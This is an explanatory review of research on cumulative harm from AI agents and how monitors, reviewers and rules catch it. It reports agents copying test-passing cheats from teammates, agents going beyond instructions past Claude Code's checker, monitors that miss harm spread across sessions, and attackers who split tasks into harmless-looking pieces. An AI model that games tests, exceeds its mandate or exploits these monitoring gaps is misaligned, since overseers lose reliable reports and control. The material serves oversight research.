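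In the other 647 pairs, the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared. Agents ended with every test passing 56.6% of the time when working on their own code and 54.3% of the time when working on the developers' code. After the researchers removed tasks that earlier changes had already completed and 18 they couldn't check, the difference was 2.7 percentage points in favour of the agents' code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

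This counts against treating erosion as harm in itself. Pan and colleagues also compared the agents' changes with the developers' on complexity and five other properties, and none of these predicted which code would hinder the next task. The test was mild, though. Each sequence has only three tasks, and the developers' own patches changed a median of 17 lines, whereas SlopCodeBench has agents build whole programs over as many as eight checkpoints. Neither of the two models is among the strongest of late 2026. Erosion might still cause problems over fifty changes, or for a person who has to read the code, but neither experiment tested this.

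Work that passes every test can also contain errors. One agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. It corrected only the lines that the task used, while the human developer had added a definition that covered the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. On the third task, newer code needed the missing definition, and eight of ten tests failed.

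### Many small errors or a few large ones

In document editing, the evidence suggests that damage comes mainly from a few large errors. A count of edits would be a poor warning, since a run of twenty may contain several serious failures or none. A running total of damage would be better, but it requires the deployer to measure the damage from each edit. With that measurement, the deployer can intervene immediately after a ten-point loss, without waiting for the total to reach a limit.

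Bahidika's tiers would not provide that measurement, because they rate an action by its stakes and reversibility before it happens. Editing a file that has a backup looks safe on both counts, but the backup helps only if somebody notices the damage in time. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, only about a quarter of the loss was missing content. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, which is much harder to spot.

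A real edit is supposed to change the document, so the deployer can't treat every difference from the original as an error. But it can check the things that should stay the same. After an agent sorts a ledger into categories, for example, the number of entries and the total spending should match the original. For code, the equivalent is to run all the earlier tests after every change, as Pan and colleagues recommend.

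A check that compares each version of a document with the previous one has the same gap as the refund limit. If it tolerates any loss below ten points, an agent can lose five points at every edit and still pass. Comparing each version with the last one a person approved would catch this by the second edit.

Erosion fits the pattern of many small errors much better, because each change may be acceptable and only a measurement of the whole program shows the trend. However, it also has the weakest evidence of harm. DELEGATE-52 is the only one of these experiments that measured the size of separate losses, so the evidence for a few large errors comes from one stress test with older models. The result does not carry over to refunds, where a large loss can only consist of small ones.

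### Errors that spread between agents

In the experiments described so far, each agent was affected only by its own mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told them not to write special code to get past a test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing the expected answer into the program.

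When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose a deployer tests agents singly, finds the 7% rate and then runs a team of 16. Multiplying the two gives an expected total of about one cheat per round. But if the system accepts that cheat and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them will probably cheat in the next round. Seeing an accepted cheat raises the expected number of errors, which ordinary clustering does not do, so a rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to the total for a team.

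The 94% figure is for only one model. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Whether cheating spread also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

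A better check on each action gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated too. Correcting the record afterwards also had a limited effect in another experiment, where cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

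Timing mattered more. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and the file did not label the cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When a cheat was already marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. An overseer who adds up errors at the end of the day may therefore get an accurate total, but too late to prevent most of the copying.

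## Experiments on reviewers and monitors that see earlier actions

To prevent harm, an overseer has to judge each action before it happens, in light of what the agent has already done. The overseer may be a person or a monitor (a program that checks actions automatically). Experiments published in 2026 gave both kinds of overseer a record of the agent's earlier actions. The record helped a great deal, but mainly against one kind of cumulative harm, in which the steps of a single task combine into a forbidden act.

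### Tracing where a file came from

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the source of the invoice example, proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger to show what an agent's request would amount to. In the example, the agent had built report.csv from raw invoice rows, although the user had allowed the auditor to see only summary totals.

A recorder logs every tool call with its actual inputs and effects, without using the agent's description of its work. From the log, the ledger builds a graph that links each file to the files it came from, the places the agent copied it to and the people who gained access to it. The ledger treats each new file the agent writes as one that may contain something from all of its inputs. If the agent makes draft.csv from the raw invoices and then makes report.csv from draft.csv, the graph includes the invoices in the ancestry of both files.

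This assumption is deliberately cautious. Ancestry alone isn't enough to judge an action, since a legitimate page of totals also descends from the raw invoices. The monitor therefore also considers how the agent derived the file. It compares the action's likely effect with the user's original instruction and returns one of three verdicts. It returns "unknown" if the records needed to judge the action are incomplete, so that a gap in the records isn't mistaken for evidence of safety. Otherwise, it returns "violation" if the effect would break the instruction and "allowed" if it would not.

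### What reviewers did with the history

The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke the user's instruction. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
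| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the instruction.

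Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the added benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests when shown the log and 29 of 120 when shown the statement. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

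Reviewers with the best screen also refused 14% of legitimate requests, which would matter more outside the experiment. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, they would stop about eight unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones.

In practice, reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably start approving nearly everything. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, and most approved it. In a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions through ordinary prompts approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. The three experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but the spread in their results is a reason not to expect the ledger study's percentages in a real office.

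### What the monitor caught

The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in real use the monitor has to find the consequences itself. The researchers tested the monitor separately on 240 scripted decision points, half of them violations. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations (86.2%) and 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the action itself. Without its memory of earlier actions, it detected 16 of the 80 cumulative violations (20.0%). With the memory but without the links between files, it detected 48.

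The monitor also needed the user's instruction, which gave it a rule to compare the agent's past actions with. Without the instruction, cumulative detection fell to 30 of 80, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120.

*NEXUS* (2026) reports an even starker result from 120 sessions, in which its monitor caught every critical step with memory and none without it. This is partly because the test was designed so that no single step contained the full unsafe pattern. The monitor also has a rule that is closer to a running total, though it counts unsafe attempts rather than the harm they do. In one session, with the count at three, the monitor asked for confirmation before a file read that would otherwise have passed.

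When the ledger's monitor was used as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Completed legitimate tasks fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

When the researchers withheld part of the records, cumulative detection fell to 63.8%, and agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks, because the gate stopped whatever it couldn't trace. Incomplete records are probably normal for an agent that works across email, file storage and other companies' services. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing. That would save some legitimate work but give people more requests to review.

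The 80 cumulative violations in these tests are only five variants each of 16 scenarios, and the agents ran on models with only about 8 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong or incomplete consequence statement. Longer sessions may also be harder to monitor. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a monitor called Sentinel missed 37 violations, and leaks that built up over a session were among the main types. Sentinel kept only a flat list of the documents an agent had read, which may not be enough once the agent has read dozens.

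Seeing earlier parts of a session can lead a checker to allow actions it should block. Claude Code's checker, which is in commercial use, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the whole session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action or a request to "clean up" that didn't mention deletion. The checker did worse on this set when Anthropic also gave it the agent's own messages and the tools' output.

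### Predicting a violation

The ledger is used to judge the next action, but Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tried to predict violations several steps ahead. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Rules use these to assign the agent one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that reads a sensitive file is at the mild level, and if it then takes an irreversible network action, such as sending an email, that counts as a violation.

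The researchers modelled movement between levels as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. They estimated the chances from 285 runs. An agent at mild has a 13% chance of going straight to violated on the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 74% chance of staying where it is. From elevated, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The chance that an agent at mild commits a violation within two steps is therefore:

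0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Repeating the calculation gives a chance of about 46% within five steps. The monitor intervenes when this chance exceeds a chosen cut-off. Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows from a model with no state for finishing the task. They acknowledge that real agents finish and stop.

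In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs with violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step without any history caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. When it also saw the last three actions, it caught 57.9% of the violations and flagged 47.1% of the safe runs.

However, the monitor may have learned little beyond which type of task an agent was doing. It uses a separate Markov chain for each of four types. All 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of 157 system administration and debugging runs did. If the test set had the same proportions, a rule that flagged only communication and data-handling runs, and flagged all of them, would also catch 36 of 38 runs with violations and wrongly flag 4 of 34 without.

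At every level, the estimated chance of a violation within five steps was 56–67% in data-handling tasks and below 5% in the two technical types. The monitor worked best with a cut-off of about 40–50%, which would flag every data-handling run and no technical run, whatever the agent did.

Some of the labelled violations may also be false positives, because the labelling system didn't inspect the content of emails. An agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary could still be counted as leaking data.

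*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on the SafetyDrift runs. The network keeps a compact summary of the run so far and estimates the immediate danger and the accumulating risk at each proposed action. On held-out SafetyDrift runs, it intervened before the harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It also flagged 3.7% of safe runs, which is consistent with one false alarm among 27. DreamGuard also reads the task instruction, so it too may have learned to recognise risky types of task.

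With the same settings on three other benchmarks, the monitor flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe runs. On one, ASSE-Security, it intervened before the harmful step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Lin and colleagues explain that these benchmarks mostly contain immediate dangers, which give less warning. Even so, a deployer could not count on the SafetyDrift figures holding in a new setting.

A monitor can also warn too early. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 synthetic runs. They marked the turn with the first sign of danger and the turn after which the harm would be irreversible. A good monitor would step in between the two. In one run, the agent learns that some files carry a "critical asset" tag and later tries to delete them in bulk without confirmation.

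GPT-4o, the best of the 16 models tested, stopped in the right window and named the right type of risk in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.61% of runs and too late in only 0.44%. Some reacted to alarming words. After the researchers replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops moved into the right window. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may do better.

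The three sets of results are hard to compare because the researchers score early warnings differently. SafetyDrift and DreamGuard count a flag at the very start of a run as a success if a violation follows, but PASTABench counts it as an error if nothing has gone wrong yet. PASTABench has no safe runs, though, so it can't show how often a monitor would interrupt harmless work. A useful test would include safe runs and penalise premature stops.

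### Tired reviewers and false confidence

An early warning helps only if the person who receives it still reads warnings. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity and Anthropic both identify a core vulnerability called approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop examining them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the seven-month period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved during that time, and the study had no measure of code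 quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their past approvals are therefore weak evidence of what they want, and a monitor that learns from them could be learning from approvals given out of fatigue. Many users avoid prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files.

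*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request, and finds that sending everything to that reviewer is less safe than sending only some of it. The result comes from a model, not from real people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured over a session. A cumulative monitor may therefore lose part of its benefit if its alerts add to the prompts people already receive.

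People may engage more when they review a whole task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. A plan can show how steps combine before the agent takes any of them. Still, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans. The agent may also depart from the plan later.

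A clearer summary can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. With an ordinary record of the agent's steps, they were right 72.9% of the time. A new screen listed each requirement of the task, marked whether the agent had met it and linked to the evidence. With this screen, they were right 77.1% of the time, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

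With the new screen, people who spotted a wrong answer did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.82 instead of 3.64 on a seven-point scale. The marks relied on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly assessed as met still got a green tick. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this fault by using recorded events. In its user study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log, but an incorrect statement might well produce the same false confidence.

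### What tests of a single session leave out

Nearly all of these experiments cover one agent in one short session. Agents in the ledger experiment could take at most 15 actions, and SafetyDrift's runs had between 2 and 25 steps. Neither experiment tested actions repeated over months or crowding by agents with different owners. A longer memory would not be enough, because most of these monitors record what kinds of things have happened but don't add up how much.

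SafetyDrift records the highest sensitivity level reached, so an agent that has read one confidential file is in the same state as one that has read ten thousand. DreamGuard averages its estimates of build-up over time, and an average of small risks stays small no matter how long the agent continues. CUSUM, by contrast, adds up each day's excess loss.

The ledger could stop the forty $50 refunds if the retailer's instructions set a limit for each customer and the monitor added up the amounts. The ledger would still miss the twenty wrong refunds a day and the volunteers' 167 hours of review, because neither total appears in the record of any one session.

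Some violations can't be established from one run, even with a complete record. Suppose a lender allows its agent to consider an applicant's income but not their health records. A refusal may look the same whether or not the health records influenced it, and only comparing many decisions would reveal the difference. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this type. To catch them, an overseer must accept false alarms, audit many cases afterwards or compare runs while the agent is working.

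Comparing runs can miss leaks or raise false alarms. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a narrow comparison detected 99.7% of leaks in the part of the output it covered but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. A broader comparison detected 90.4% of those other leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

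## Records from deployed agents

Evidence about repetition and crowding has to come from records of real use, because repetition happens over months and crowding involves strangers. Nobody's records are complete. Developers can see what kinds of actions their customers' agents take, but often can't tell which actions belong together. The people who receive agents' work can count it, but seldom know who or what sent it.

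### What developers can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's model Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could do substantial harm). About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic describes the vast majority of the actions as low-risk but gives no percentage.

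These figures support the assumption behind action tiers, that most actions need little review, but the total number of irreversible actions can still be large. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, that is eight a day, or nearly 3,000 a year. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where many actions are edits that someone can undo. A customer-service agent may well take more irreversible actions, because Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer.

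The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. But some customers may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so supervision was less common in the tasks where small steps have the most opportunity to combine.

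Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

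That is a sensible way to supervise a single task. Users most often interrupted to add technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), all of which a user can notice while the agent works. A user who watches one task at a time is less likely to notice a small error that recurs across hundreds of tasks.

These data end in early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Since Anthropic made its automatic checker the default, the share of actions that no person approves has presumably grown. The number of actions has probably grown too. A second usage study by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

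Anthropic also had no reliable way to link an API customer's separate requests into sessions, so its risk figures describe actions one at a time. Claude could read the conversation history that came with a request, so it might have noticed the fortieth $50 refund to one customer, but it couldn't have noticed twenty wrong refunds to twenty customers. Automated cryptocurrency trading had an average risk score of 2.2, not far above the 1.7 for sending meeting reminders, but that score is for a single trade and doesn't reflect how many the agent makes.

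People can also exploit this blind spot deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had broken the work into pieces that looked harmless, so the harm was visible only across tasks.

### Sorting incidents by what happened next

Bahidika started from recorded harm instead, in a pilot study of the AI Incident Database. This is a public catalogue of incidents involving AI of every kind, not just agents, and by April 2026 it listed 1,449 of them, the earliest from 1983. For 177 incidents, reviewers using a scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had rated both how autonomously the system acted and how much tangible harm followed. Bahidika used those two ratings to give each incident a tier:

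| Recorded harm | Low autonomy | Medium autonomy | High autonomy | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (negligible) | 78 | 10 | 31 | 1 |
| Harm issue (minor) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 if autonomy is low, otherwise 2 |
| Near miss (moderate) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 if autonomy is low, otherwise 3 |
| Harm event (severe) | 15 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

This puts 121 incidents (68%) in Tier 1, 9 in Tier 2, 6 in Tier 3 and 41 (23%) in Tier 4. The pilot assigns each tier from the harm that followed, not from what a deployer could have known beforehand, and it leaves out reversibility. The percentages therefore don't show what share of agents' actions is safe to automate or what share deployers should forbid.

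The pilot automatically puts every harm event in Tier 4, so the 23% is just the share of these incidents that ended in tangible harm. If two highly autonomous delivery robots made the same turn, and one hit a pedestrian while the other just missed, the first turn would go in Tier 4 and the second in Tier 3, though nobody could have told them apart beforehand. The 68% consists almost entirely of incidents with no recorded tangible harm, some of which may have involved privacy violations or unfair treatment.

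The pilot's tier assignments are also inconsistent. Its table puts all 41 harm events in Tier 4, but Bahidika moves the 15 with low autonomy to Tier 2 when assessing which events the tiers would have prevented, and concludes that a Tier 4 ban would have applied to the other 26 (63%). If Tier 2 is right for those 15, the top tier holds only 26 of the 177 incidents, or 15% instead of 23%. If the table is right, the ban would have applied to all 41, but only because Bahidika classifies every harmful action as forbidden after the fact.

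Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action. If the reviewers used the term in the same way, someone had approved the action in those 15 events, which are more than a third of the harm events. Tier 2, which only notifies a person, would then have meant less review than there already was. However, agreement on autonomy varied between pairs of reviewers, from 0.44 to 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

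Bahidika calls the pilot exploratory and wants other researchers to rate the incidents again. A more useful test would have raters assign a tier to each action that led up to an incident, without seeing the outcome. Incidents in which every action was rated Tier 1 or 2 would be the ones that action tiers miss. The pilot can't identify these incidents because it gives each incident a single rating.

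### Harm that never becomes an incident

Even that test would probably undercount cumulative harm, because the database holds only events that somebody noticed and reported. Harm that builds up suddenly can get into the database, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million in under an hour in 2012 to a flood of automated orders. Slow harm is harder to notice. The refund agent's errors could continue for a year without any day standing out, and if the retailer did find out, it would have little reason to publicise the loss.

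Crowding is even less likely to appear in the database, because no single system causes the harm. If a volunteer quits after receiving a thousand unsolicited contributions, nobody can say which agent was responsible, and the last one may have been better than most. A shortage of such cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The people who bear the burden often have better records, because they can count what they receive.

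### A queue at an open-source project

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes the growth in pull requests at Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine that Lamb helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Spending ten minutes on each of 500 pull requests would take 83 hours, and some changed more than 1,000 lines.

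Lamb infers from the speed and volume of the new pull requests that most came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. Lamb thinks most of the people involved probably meant well, since asking an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects isn't obviously malicious.

The project responded by limiting contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb explains that some people had been sending ten or more in a day. The limit stops any one account from flooding the queue and makes contributors choose what matters most to them. The limit doesn't restrict the number of accounts, and on 1 December the number of open pull requests was still rising.

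DataFusion had more success with a change to how it tests contributions. It used to test every contribution on servers shared with other Apache projects. Tests normally started within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The project now runs them on each contributor's own GitHub allowance, and the wait is back to minutes. Because contributors supply the computing time for their own tests, having more contributors no longer lengthens the wait. It is hard to see how contributors could also supply the reviewers' attention that their work needs.

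Some of the damage was to the code. Different authors sent patches to the part of DataFusion that plans nested queries, and each patch added a special case for some new query. The patches kept introducing bugs that gave wrong results, until the maintainers stopped the series and began work on a general design. A reviewer might have caught the bugs in any one patch, but the need for a new design was much easier to see from the whole series.

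Lamb used to give new contributors priority, partly to help them learn, but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. No single pull request caused that change, and some of the people it hurts are beginners who would have written their own code.

Other open-source projects have had problems like DataFusion's. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects had the worst problems with AI slop, or low-quality generated work. Maintainers of these projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

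### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, tried a per-person limit on a larger scale. Volunteer moderators check submissions to the site. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators stepped in when a submitter went well above it. A human clerk puts the same unstated limit on small refunds. Monthly submissions then roughly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

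From 1 October, each person could submit only two papers per calendar month. theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on Mastodon that the rule counts rejected papers but not those a co-author submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would avoid the limit by having different co-authors submit.

Submissions rose about 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, and the total might have been higher without the limit, so one month can't show that the limit had no effect.

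Limiting each submitter does not limit the total, because the number of submitters can grow. At two papers each, 21,076 submitters would be enough to produce October's total. Since January, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author, which may slow that growth but does not cap the number of submitters.

The limit could still help the moderators. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If so, the moderators' workload could fall even while submissions rise. The receptor here is the moderators' hours, and the monthly count of papers only roughly measures the burden on them.

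The limit may also discourage researchers from splitting one study into several articles. Gault reports that arXiv had noticed more of these "salami papers". An author limited to two submissions a month has a reason to put the whole study into one.

A limit per person achieves more when a few people cause most of the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular open-source projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, from 1,074 authors. One author had sent 52, but the median was one. Even a rule that allowed each author only one such pull request ever would have left 1,074 of the 1,786, or 60%.

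The number of marked pull requests opened each month rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, though it was nearly flat from May onwards. Some of the rise may come from maintainers using the label more often. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any marked pull requests, and two of those projects accounted for 42% of the total. The count excludes unwanted contributions that maintainers closed without marking, so Raskin and colleagues have better evidence about who sends slop than about how much there is.

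### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) to report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts under the draft guidance: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused it, and for most incidents no later than 15 days after learning of it.

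The European Commission issued the guidance as a draft in September 2025 and invited comments on it (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates.

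Many agents will fall outside the duty even after that, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include issuing refunds or writing code. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

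A duty based on incidents also suits single events better than accumulated harm. Stewart's example involves hiring, where systems are on the high-risk list. Three hiring stages each comply with a rule on selection rates but together break it. No single rejection looks like a serious incident, and the violation appears only when someone calculates the rate for all applicants across all the stages. The definition of a serious incident doesn't exclude such a pattern, but no event prompts anyone to look for it. If three companies supply the three stages, possibly none of them has the figures needed to calculate the overall rate.

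The Act covers more than single events. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) also applies the reporting duty to "widespread infringements", which are roughly unlawful practices that harm people's collective interests in several member states. Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout those systems' lifetime. A provider that supplied the systems for all three hiring stages and monitored them well could find the pattern. But each provider monitors only its own systems, so neither duty would give anyone a total for the harm that many companies' agents cause together.

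## How cumulative impact assessment is done

Environmental assessors have been estimating cumulative effects since the 1970s. The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* traces the practice partly to agencies that handled many permit applications for similar projects and realised they had to consider neighbouring projects together. American guidelines first mentioned cumulative effects in 1973, and federal regulations defined them in 1978.

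Those regulations implement the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before deciding what to build, fund or permit. *Cumulative impact* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the 1978 definition. A cumulative impact is the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. It can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of ...".

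The definition covers both repeated actions and actions concentrated in one area. An agency considering a permit for one factory had to take account of the neighbouring factories, even if it had no power over them.

Assessors of cumulative impact start with the receptor, meaning whatever is affected, and estimate the effects on it from every source, whereas an ordinary assessment starts with the project and estimates what it will change. For example, a trout in a shrinking river is affected by how much water is left, regardless of who took the rest.

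### One river, step by step

The International Association for Impact Assessment divides cumulative impact assessment into six steps. *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), written for Canada's assessment agency, uses five, but the content is much the same. To see how the steps work, suppose a company needs a federal permit to build a bottling plant that would take 20 litres a second from a river.

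The assessors first choose the receptors, usually a few things that people value and the project could affect. Here they choose the river's trout, which are most at risk in August, when the water is lowest. Trout numbers are hard to predict, so the assessors use the August flow as an indicator.

Assessors then set boundaries in space and time, which should fit the receptor rather than the building site. Water that a farm takes upstream is missing downstream, so the study area is the whole watershed, all the land that drains into the river. A study of only the mile of river around the plant would leave out most of the farms. The study period runs from before the first large withdrawals to the end of the plant's working life.

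Within those boundaries, the assessors list the other actions that affect the trout. Farms and a town already take 240 litres a second. Three more withdrawals are reasonably foreseeable, because a housing estate has approval and two farms have applied for permits. The assessors have to judge which future actions to include. An approved estate clearly belongs on the list and a rumoured one probably doesn't, but many plans fall in between.

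| August flow | Litres per second |
| --- | --- |
| Natural flow | 1,000 |
| Existing withdrawals | −240 |
| **Flow today** | **760** |
| Bottling plant | −20 |
| Housing estate | −35 |
| First farm | −25 |
| Second farm | −20 |
| **Expected flow** | **660** |
| Least flow the trout need | 700 |

The baseline could be the river's natural flow or today's flow. Today's flow is easier to measure, but it leaves out the 240 litres a second the river has already lost. Suppose each new project takes 3% of the remaining flow, and its assessors compare the river only with its state just before the project. After twelve projects the river has lost about 31% of its water, but no assessor has reported a loss of more than 3%. The International Association for Impact Assessment therefore recommends describing past conditions and trends as well as present ones. An overseer who compares each version of an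 agent's document only with the previous version can miss a large total change in the same way.

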